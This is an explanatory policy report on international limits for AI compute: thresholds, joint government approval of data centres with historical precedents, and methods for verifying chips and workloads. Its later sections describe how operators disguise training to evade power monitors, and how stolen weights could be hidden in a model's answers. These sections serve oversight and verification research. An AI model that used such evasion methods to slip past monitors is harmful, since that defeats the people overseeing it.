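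Scher and colleagues defend low thresholds in general. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limits too high could be disastrous. They accept that their plan would impose costs on industry, give up some benefits of AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, but they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. Someone who thinks that danger is remote will probably still find a threshold of 16 too low.

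Enforcement is a more serious problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which is over 600 times the limit of 16. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling equipment, and 16 would draw about 16 kilowatts.

Governments would therefore have to track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this remains possible however low the threshold is, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The remaining problem would be chips sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of these may be unaccounted for, enough for about 60,000 clusters of 16.

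A few thousand small clusters working separately would be less worrying than one large hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At full speed, that many chips would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. Lowering the limit from 100 chips to 16 would do little to stop a government that could hide 10,000.

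Sixteen chips may be too many for someone who worries about how existing models are used. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each. At the illustrative speeds used earlier, they could run 320 sessions without any monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider current AI applications safe enough to keep.

### Keeping the thresholds up to date

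A fixed computing threshold can become outdated within a few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises this objection to the EU and US rules, noting that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. It also points out that regulators rely on companies' self-reported figures. Developers might stay below a threshold by splitting a training run across several sites, training a finished model further, or using distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one.

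The draft treaties partly address smaller models built from larger ones. Aguirre would count the computing power used to train the large model towards the smaller model's total. Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit for post-training and have inspectors check the chips directly instead of relying on companies' reports.

Another objection is that limits on training don't cover improvements made afterwards. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) criticises regulation based on the assumption that AI improves mainly through ever larger initial training runs, which it says recent events have undermined. The objection applies most clearly to Al Ramiah and colleagues' threshold, which covers only training. It also applies to Scher and colleagues' limits, since a permitted model could become more capable by using more computation per answer. Aguirre's limits include that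 computation but are high enough to allow a great deal of it.

More efficient software would weaken all these thresholds. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and admits that if this pace held for the most capable AI, a limit on computation would not be useful for long. Aguirre responds that an international agency could lower the limit, and that even a temporary limit would give governments valuable time.

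Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered such progress the plan's main weakness, because governments can't easily block it by monitoring large data centres. A few people with modest computers may find a better algorithm, so a research ban would have to cover much more than the facilities that inspectors visit. A ban might still slow progress if most important experiments need many chips.

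Miotti's 2023 treaty provides for a review at least once a year, with the thresholds expected to fall. Because the treaty also bans possession and use, each reduction would apply to models already in use. If governments lowered the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, a hospital that had lawfully used a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to switch it off. Under the other drafts, governments could lower the limits on new training without taking existing models away from anyone, but those models would then stay in use even if they proved more dangerous than governments had thought.

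## How would approval by several governments work?

Under cross-jurisdiction approval, a company would need authorities in more than one country to approve before it could add AI capacity. Depending on the agreement between the countries, the authorities could refuse because the site was insecure or because enough AI was already running. The draft treaties on computing power leave this procedure out or mention it only in passing, but governments have run similar systems for computers, wild animals and medical opioids.

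### One application from filing to renewal

This example is invented, but parts of it come from published plans. The authorities of the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan have agreed to decide jointly on each new block of AI chips. An American cloud company wants to switch on 10,000 H100-equivalents in India.

The company applies to the Indian regulator because the chips will be in India. The application lists the serial number and purchase record of every chip, the building and its power supply, the models that will run there, and those models' safety test results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar requirements for large data centres. Operators would have to account for every data-centre chip they bought, protect models from attack, and report customers who used leading models for high-risk purposes.

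The Indian regulator inspects the site, checks that the new block fits within India's share of any agreed total, and sends the file to the other four authorities. They have 60 days to approve, refuse with reasons or ask for more evidence. Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, which covers chip monitoring, suggests what they might ask for. It lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and the operator's declarations about its workloads, which the inspecting agency could check by rerunning the workloads at its own facility.

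If enough authorities agree, the company receives a twelve-month permit to run models that have passed the members' tests on those 10,000 chips at that address. At the illustrative rate of 20 sessions per chip, it could run 200,000 sessions at once and start and stop them as it liked. It would have to apply again to add chips, move them or run an untested model.

Before the year ends, the company applies for renewal. The agreement has to settle what happens if the authorities haven't decided by the expiry date. If the chips must stop, a slow or hostile authority could idle equipment that cost about $400 million. If the chips may keep running, investors face less risk, but the authorities can reduce the total only when enough of them agree.

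### Why approve capacity instead of instances?

The company in the earlier examples runs 2 million sessions on 100,000 chips. If an average session lasted ten minutes, more than 3,300 would start every second, or 288 million a day. Officials could not read that many applications, so software would have to decide, and it could check little more than whether the total was still below the limit. This would be an ordinary quota, and no government would judge individual cases.

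Waiting for permission would also make agents much less useful. An agent halfway through a task may start a hundred sub-agents that run for a few minutes each. If every one needed approval from both China and the EU, getting approval would probably take much longer than running them.

If each permit covered 10,000 chips, the same company would need ten a year, which would leave time for tests, inspections and arguments. The drawback is that the authorities would be approving an amount of hardware, and the same hardware can run more AI as software improves. They could allow for this by renewing each permit for fewer chips.

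The governments would also have to stop operators from dividing large sites into small ones. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres above a certain capacity, such as 1,000 chips. They add that regulators may need to consider the distance between clusters and the speed of their connections, because an operator could otherwise keep each cluster below the threshold and use several together.

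### How the voting rule changes the outcome

Suppose each of the five authorities approves a sound application with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the application succeeds with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If any three are enough, its chance is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals:

10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 0.9^5 ≈ 0.99.

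On these numbers a simple majority looks far better. But the authorities also have to stop bad applications. Suppose that another site has poor security, and that each authority would miss the problem and approve it with probability 0.3:

| Approval needed from | Sound application succeeds | Flawed application succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.2% |
| Any four | 92% | 3% |
| Any three | 99% | 16% |
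| A weighted majority | 94% | 10% |
| The exporting and importing states | 81% | 9% |
| Any one, with the others recognising its licence | Nearly 100% | 83% |

Requiring four approvals here lets through nearly as many sound applications as a simple majority does, but stops most of the flawed ones that a majority would accept.

In the weighted vote, the United States and China have 35 votes each, the other three members have 10 each, and an application needs 60 to pass. Together, the two large powers can approve any application. If one of them objects, the other needs the votes of all three smaller members. Raising the requirement from 60 to 70 would give the United States and China a veto each and leave the smaller members with no influence, because their 30 votes could not change any result. A government should therefore check which coalitions can win before it accepts a share of the votes.

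Under mutual recognition, a licence from one member is valid in all of them, so a company would apply to the most lenient. Countries avoid much of this problem by agreeing on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues give the example of China, which accepts foreign flight crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Minimum standards work well for pilots' competence, but a cap on quantity would need a separate quota for each country, or one generous government could use up everyone's allowance.

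Real governments wouldn't decide independently, because they would read the same test results and so be more likely to approve or refuse together. If they always agreed, a sound application would have a 90% chance of approval under every rule in the table. Governments may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the application. If one of the five refused everything, no application would pass under a unanimity rule, but 95% of sound applications would still pass under a simple majority.

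The same arithmetic applies to delay. If each of the five authorities has a 10% chance of missing the 60-day deadline, an application that needs all five approvals will be late 41% of the time. An application that needs approval from any three of them will be late less than 1% of the time, if the authorities that meet the deadline approve it.

### CoCom and the single objection

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, made decisions by unanimous agreement. The United States and its allies used the committee from 1950 to 1994 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members never signed a treaty establishing it. Their delegates met in private in Paris and maintained lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses.

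A British company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland applied to the British government. For some less sensitive goods, the government could issue the licence itself and report it to the committee. For the rest, it had to decide whether to support the sale and, if it did, ask the committee for an exception. Every member could examine the request, and a single objection blocked it.

CoCom also had to choose a unit for computers, and it used measures of processing speed. Members repeatedly raised the limits as ordinary machines became faster than the ones they had meant to control. With a deployment cap, governments would instead have a reason to lower the limit as software became more efficient.

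After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States refused to agree to exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, and largely kept to this policy until 1989. European companies lost business as a result, even when their own governments supported the sale. The United States also had leverage because many European products contained American parts, and it required its own licence to re-export them.

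The committee could refuse an export, but it relied on each member to police its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the electronic controls. Toshiba Machine had described the machines as a simpler type when it applied for a licence. The sale became public only in 1987.

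CoCom's members accepted each other's vetoes because they shared an adversary and depended on American protection. A joint system with China would include the adversary. Its vetoes would also do more harm to the country being blocked. A CoCom veto lost the exporting country a contract, whereas a foreign veto on a new data centre would deprive the host country of computing capacity that its own banks, hospitals and perhaps armed forces wanted.

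After the Cold War, the members replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members still agree on lists of items to control, but each decides for itself whether to license an export, so none can veto another's exports.

### Refusals for unrelated reasons

A government with a veto can use it to win concessions on other issues. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour on November 19, 2026, and that farm exports, Iran, tariffs and chip controls were all sources of friction or opportunity between them. If the two governments also had to approve each other's data centres, China could hold up an American permit until Washington relaxed its chip controls, and the United States could hold up a Chinese one until Beijing bought more soybeans.

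Such bargaining can benefit both sides. A government that gains little from a particular data centre might approve it in return for something it values more. But a safety decision then depends partly on unrelated matters, such as soybean prices. An agreement could discourage this by limiting the grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and sending disputes to a panel. A determined government could still invent a security concern, but it would have to defend it.

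Applications also contain secrets. From a full application, China would learn how many chips an American company has, where they are and which models they run. If the American authority removed those details, China would have less reason to trust the application and might reject it. Trager and colleagues write that states probably used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn about nuclear technology, and they expect some states to try to learn about AI through an AI agency. They would therefore have each country's own regulator examine its companies. That protects secrets better than joint review, but the other governments then have to assess whether they can trust the regulator, since they don't assess the data centre themselves.

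### Two permits for one shipment

Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which took effect in 1975, a trader in the most threatened species needs permission from both the importing and the exporting country.

A hunter who wants to bring a leopard trophy from Namibia to Germany needs a permit from each government. Germany issues the import permit first, after checking that the import won't harm the species' survival and that its purpose isn't mainly commercial. Namibia can then issue an export permit if its scientists find that the export won't threaten the species and its officials are satisfied that the hunter obtained the animal legally. Each consignment needs its own permit, and the hunter must use the export permit within six months. For less threatened species, an export permit is normally enough.

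CITES members have also agreed on how many leopard skins and trophies certain countries may export each year. This combines a yearly limit with approval for each shipment, as a deployment cap might do for chips. But the convention has little control over what happens inside a country, so under a similar AI agreement, a government that made its own chips and ran them at home would not need a permit from any other government.

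A closer model is the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which is meant to provide enough morphine and similar drugs for medicine while keeping them from illegal markets. Every year, each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need. The International Narcotics Control Board, a group of 13 experts, reviews and publishes the estimates. It makes the estimate for any country that sends none, and a 1972 amendment lets it publish its own figure when it disagrees with a government. The estimates limit what a country may manufacture and import.

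Suppose a Kenyan supplier wants to buy morphine from a British manufacturer. Kenya issues an import certificate that names the drug, the quantity, both companies and the period in which the shipment must arrive. Britain needs this certificate before it can authorise the export. A copy of the British authorisation travels with the morphine, and Kenya later returns the authorisation with a note of how much arrived. If Kenya's imports would exceed its estimate, the Board tells other governments to stop authorising exports for the rest of the year. They may make an exception if Kenya raises its estimate or if sick people urgently need the drug.

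For AI, each country would file a yearly estimate of the computing power it needs, and both the exporting and importing governments would approve every large shipment of chips. When the chips arrived, the importing country would confirm how many it had received, and its record would have to match the exporter's. A government that imported more than its estimate would lose access to further shipments, without anyone having to agree on a special punishment.

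The number of patients sets a rough limit on how much morphine a country can honestly claim to need, but demand for computing power has no such limit, so governments would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Chips also last for years, so estimates of new purchases would have to take existing stocks into account. Poor countries might get too few chips. Many request much less morphine than their patients need, partly because their health systems are weak, and a country with few engineers could similarly underestimate its need for chips.

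Paired permits for hardware also have a gap for rented chips. A company in one country can rent chips located in another, so the state that receives the chips isn't necessarily the state where their user is based. To close this gap, governments would have to treat large rentals as exports or ask cloud companies to report their foreign customers.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries, which would avoid most of these individual decisions. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would check whether a country has adopted agreed rules for civilian AI and can enforce them. The country's own regulator would then license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and large data centres. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

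Countries would comply to avoid losing access to trade. Members would refuse goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to send that country advanced chips. Each country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually need political will to punish a rule-breaker, but under this system the punishment would be automatic, and they would have to act to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to start, and that if one important market left, others could loosen their rules too.

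The IAIO would make fewer decisions than a body that approved data centres, and it would see fewer company secrets. Small states that couldn't afford their own AI inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. But certification alone wouldn't limit quantity, because a certified country could license any number of data centres that met the standard. Members could turn the scheme into a deployment cap by making certification depend on staying below a national total, which the trade restrictions would then help to enforce.

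Someone would also have to decide which countries passed. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted votes, permanent seats for certain states, and consensus, which they think tends to favour powerful states in practice. They also mention the IAEA's board, which reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give the leading countries a reason to join, but they would also be the main countries the organisation had to judge.

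### A single agency or a single developer

PauseAI (2025), a campaign group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, would give more power to an international agency. The agency would approve new training runs above a certain size, as well as deployments, after testers had looked for dangerous abilities. "Deployment" here seems to mean the release of a model. The proposal doesn't mention the number of copies, so it is closer to type approval than to a cap.

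PauseAI wants the treaty to be made through a process that no single country can veto, because ordinary treaty negotiations are slow. It also considers US and Chinese involvement crucial. These requirements are hard to combine. Other countries could outvote the United States, but the treaty would then not cover most of the leading AI companies. In practice, both countries would have a veto even if the voting rules gave them none.

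Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023 by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, jointly support the consortium and share the benefits.

Governments would refuse all applications from rival developers. If MAGIC also ran its models in its own data centres, its members could decide how many copies to run and wouldn't need to search for other copies unless someone stole the weights. The consortium's members would still need a voting rule to decide which countries' hospitals, companies and ministries got access. Their disagreements could be worse than under a permit system, because a country that lost the vote would have no other supplier.

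*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a more recent proposal intended to reduce this concentration of power. An international organisation would hold most of the computing power for leading models in a few secure facilities. At first it would make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s, when a majority vote of the Community's executive could bind six countries. The organisation could halt dangerous activity by withdrawing access to its computers and models. Individual states would keep their own ways to intervene, including against the organisation's projects.

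### Who could halt the chips?

*AI 2040*'s Plan A also lets individual states stop AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in data centres at any time, using cryptographic software on the chips. Until that technology was ready, they might rely on cruder kill switches.

If each of two governments can halt a chip, the chip runs only while both allow it. Because approval must be continuous, each government has far more power than it would under a yearly permit. This also adds the risk of halts caused by mistakes or unrelated quarrels. If each government had a 5% chance per year of causing such a halt, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 64%. The agreement could reduce this risk by letting a single government stop the chips for only a few days and requiring both to agree on anything longer. Some hospital and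 emergency systems could be exempt, though each exemption could be used to hide other work.

Under Plan A, the two governments also decide together how capable AI may become. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the same blog, both governments raise the permitted level of capability at the same time and at the same rate. Other countries eventually join without full voting membership, and in return they get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

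The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the plan unfavourably with the World Trade Organization's dispute system and finds no procedure in it for resolving disagreements between the two governments. It quotes a 2031 episode from the scenario, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, according to the scenario, a majority of nations "(weighted by bargaining clout)" will decide which training methods are too dangerous.

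The critic objects that this arrangement gives governments a well-informed way to pressure each other but no rule for settling disputes. Each government would know what the other was doing and could do it great harm, but neither could predict how a dispute would end. The critic doubts that the rule was left out by accident. A rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. A government could also misuse its power over the chips. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain from stopping the chips in both countries.

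One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one that worked. The author also argued that open research, the threat of mutual damage and case-by-case negotiation would still greatly improve on the present situation. That may well be true, but the critic questioned whether governments would sign. An official in Beijing would have to recommend putting China's economy at a rival's mercy without being able to say how the two countries would settle their first disagreement.

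If only two governments vote, neither can outvote the other, so the agreement needs a default for when they disagree. A disputed method could stay banned until both governments approve it, or stay legal until both agree to ban it. The ban would presumably fit the scenario's aims better. A country that was behind might object, because a ban would also block new methods that could help it catch up. The same choice arises for a new data centre, which could either wait for approval or start running while the governments argued.

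A good default can't help if one side would rather have no deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under a shared system. Such a system could expose sensitive research, limit military projects and weaken the Communist Party's authority. Better inspection would not remove these objections, which concern what China would have to give up rather than whether the United States would cheat.

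### When one government decides for everyone

A government can currently restrict AI far beyond its borders without asking anyone else. In June 2026, for example, a US restriction led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government was concerned that people could use Fable for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it to return after Anthropic promised to add safeguards.

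A German company that relied on Fable would have had no say in the decision and no German authority to appeal to. Shared approval wouldn't necessarily have helped, because if Germany and the United States had to approve new AI capacity together, either could block an addition but couldn't force the other to keep an existing service running. To protect foreign users, the agreement would also have to limit how suddenly a government could withdraw access, perhaps by requiring notice or an emergency period for hospitals and banks.

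The United States also decides alone on chips. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a November 2026 rule that requires American licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in those countries, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Malaysia can refuse the chips, but it can't obtain them without Washington's consent. Under a paired system like that of CITES, Malaysia would also make a formal decision about each shipment.

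### Which forum could take this on?

The most natural place for an agreement between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, is their new dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported its creation in September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments making nearly identical commitments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

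Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent mentioned one specific point of agreement, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

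Xi also wants the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The same article reports China's objections to the new American rules on remote access to chips. Both leaders support the dialogue, but it has no power to approve anything, and the governments still disagree about access to the hardware that a joint permit system would cover.

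The G20 would bring in more members, including India, Brazil and the European Union. But it works by consensus and has no permanent staff or means of enforcement, which limits what its members can do with the Carolina Principles or with the AI compact that Britain reportedly wants it to adopt. A G20 text could commit governments to start negotiations or to count their chips in the same way, but another body would have to process applications to run powerful AI systems.

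China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. A permanent organisation could employ inspectors and keep records, which the G20 cannot do. But the United States is unlikely to let a body founded by its main rival decide on American data centres, and China would probably reject one based in Washington. The organisation might be more useful to countries that import Chinese chips and models and want a say in the conditions attached to them.

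If the United States and China wanted to try joint approval, they could start with reporting instead of a veto, as CoCom did for its less sensitive goods. Each government would approve its own data centres and report the large ones to the other through the dialogue. Officials would learn whether they could agree on how to define a block of capacity, and whether the other side's reports were accurate, before either government had the right to refuse the other's data centres.

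## How could anyone check how many are running?

A government needs some way to check a rival's report on the rival's data centres. If the two governments have agreed to cap chips, inspectors must find out how many chips exist and where they are. If they have agreed to cap running instances, inspectors must also find out whether the chips are running a model, which model it is, and how many instances of it are running. Each answer depends on the ones before it, so even a perfect count of the instances in every known data centre would be of little use if a quarter of the world's chips were elsewhere.

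| What inspectors need to know | Leading method | State of the method in 2026 | Which cap needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Factory records and a registry | Feasible now for new chips | Chips and instances |
| Where they are | Site inspections, later also signals from the chips | Inspections feasible now | Chips and instances |
| Whether they are running a model | Power readings and data from the chips | Works in experiments | Instances |
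| Which model | Rerunning a sample of its answers | Works in experiments | Instances |
| How much of it | Usage records, later also chips that meter their work | Records exist, but outsiders can't yet confirm them | Instances |

The more answers a cap depends on, the more likely inspectors are to get at least one wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that they got each answer right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. They would get both of the answers that a chip cap needs 90% of the time, but all five only 77% of the time. A treaty that limited only the chips a country uses for inference would fall in between, because it would also need a reliable way to tell inference from other work.

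### Factory records and chip registries

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' sites could record each chip as it leaves the production line and follow it through testing and packaging to its data centre. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the same sites.

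Chips already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. At the illustrative rate of 20 sessions per chip, those 4.5 million chips could run 90 million sessions.

Governments could count chips better than Epoch AI, which has no power to demand sales records. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no records, and that states may stockpile chips if they expect an agreement. States may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. Barnett still considers new chips much easier to track than old ones, so a registry will be more complete if it starts early, and will become more complete as old chips wear out.

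Parts of such a system already exist in American law. Astral Codex Ten lists rules that the US government adopted in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, certify their physical security, and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

### Inspections and location checks

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images, and those it identified house just 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Most of the remaining chips would probably become known when their owners declared them on joining an agreement.

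Inspectors could then visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this could be done immediately with existing technology. But a government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

An electricity meter gives inspectors a second check. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment, so a site that declares 5,000 but uses 10 megawatts may be running undeclared chips. A meter can also confirm that chips are off, which matters if a country is allowed to own more chips than it may run. But total power use doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a climate simulation may use as much power as an AI model.

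Chips might eventually report their own locations. Several servers at known places would each send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. With enough servers, inspectors could work out the chip's general location without entering the building.

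This works only if nobody can extract the key, since anyone who had it could sign replies from elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Relying on this method from the start of an agreement would therefore be unwise, but chips that report their location could reduce the number of visits later.

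A cap on the number of chips a country may own needs no further checks, because governments would know which chips exist and which building each one is in. They would not need to know what the chips were computing.

### Telling training, inference and other work apart

When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work together in a repeating cycle of processing data, exchanging results and updating the weights, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Chips that serve customers respond to requests as they arrive, so their power use is less regular. Inspectors may be able to recognise the difference from outside the data centre.

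*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey published in April 2026, reports that earlier classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. These tests took place in ordinary cloud data centres, where nobody was trying to hide anything. At the time of the survey, researchers had not systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a program that detects AI training from simulated readings of a whole facility's power supply. The program follows the rhythm of training as it drifts, and a meter that takes two readings per second is enough. When the operator didn't hide its training, the program detected at least 96% of runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. An operator that used the best of eight concealment strategies escaped notice in up to 73%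 of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program caught at least 87% of these runs. Hiding small-scale training also took roughly two to four times as much computation to get the same result.

A single chip gives a clearer signal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded its power use ten million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

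A third approach uses readings that chips already produce for their operators. *WAVE*, an earlier method, identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) avoids this overhead by using ordinary hardware signals. Its dataset covers more than 100 hours and includes 59 training programs that the researchers disguised as inference or non-AI work. The drawback is that the readings come from the operator's own equipment rather than from a separate power meter, which an inspector could install.

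Most of this research is about detecting hidden training, because the agreements researchers have in mind would restrict training. For a deployment cap, inspectors would need to measure how many chips are doing inference. They could tolerate more errors than when looking for hidden training, because a few mistakes hardly change a large total. Taking more readings would largely correct the error if a classifier misread 3% of 100,000 chips at random, but not if it consistently mistook one popular model for a weather forecast.

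The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Developers now train many models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts. A chip that generates these attempts does much the same work as one that serves a customer. The agreement would have to specify whether such work counts toward the cap, and inspectors would need the developer's records to identify it.

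### Rerunning answers to identify the model

A power reading can show that a chip is running some language model, but a cap might apply only to models above a certain level of ability, and it might count one large model as several small ones. Inspectors would then need to know which model produced the chip's answers.

The obvious test, giving the declared model the same question and comparing answers, is difficult because models choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, answers can differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model that always chose its most likely token gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs.

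Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness by sharing the seed, the starting value used to generate random numbers. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce those random numbers exactly.

Suppose a sentence begins "The soup was too". The model gives "hot" a score of 2.0, "salty" 1.6 and "loud" 0.2, and the seed adds 0.1, 0.7 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.3 and −0.1, so the verifier expects "salty". The test then measures the gap between the expected token's total and that of the token the company actually reported:

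*gap = (score + random number) of expected token − (score + random number) of reported token*

If the company reported "salty", the gap is zero. "Hot" gives a gap of 0.2. A rounding difference might explain that if scores vary as much across the verifier's own honest runs. "Loud" gives a gap of 2.4, which suggests that a different model or a different procedure produced it. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens before deciding.

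In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the company ran the declared model honestly. If the company had compressed the weights to four bits each, the method needed only about 300 tokens to distinguish the output from honest output almost perfectly, with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting compression matters for a cap on loaded copies because compression lets the same chips hold more copies.

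Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method missed some of the smallest ones when the honest comparison runs came from several types of chip, because the rounding differences between chips were about as large. A second version compares the model's internal calculations and needs two tokens to detect four-bit compression. For this version, the company must record a short summary of those calculations as it produces each answer.

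Rerunning costs little because the verifier already has the full answer and can check all its tokens in one pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient as writing the answer. The company in the earlier examples produces 100 million tokens per second, or 8.6 trillion a day. If inspectors checked one token in 10,000 at $3 per million tokens, they would spend about $2,600 a day to monitor chips that cost $4 billion.

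The verifier needs the model's weights to use this method. Anyone can already spot-check companies that serve downloadable models, as Karvonen and colleagues did on a small scale. For a secret model, the developer would have to give the weights to a facility that both governments trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for early work on such facilities and describes trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order". Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, which many companies use to produce text faster.

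Cryptography could in principle remove the need to share the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company would prove that a certain model had produced an answer without revealing the model or the question. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needs about 2,650 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about two months. Ansari classes this method as research that is five to ten years from use.

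Secure enclaves are closer to being ready. An enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can sign a statement about the program it is running. Ansari expects companies to be able to offer this for AI models within two or three years, since Nvidia already documents the feature for some of its chips. The inspectors would have to trust whoever designed the chip, which may be hard for China if the designer is American.

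### Making sure the records are complete

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use the same test to detect theft. An attacker who controlled a company's server could hide pieces of a model's weights in the model's ordinary answers, and anyone who reassembled them could run the model elsewhere without that copy being counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights inside secure data centres, because inspectors can monitor every copy only if they know where all the copies are.

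In this design, the company records every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample, and the security team investigates any large differences. Rinberg and colleagues tested the design on four models using 500 questions. For the largest model, they calculated that hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the information in the answers, so a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

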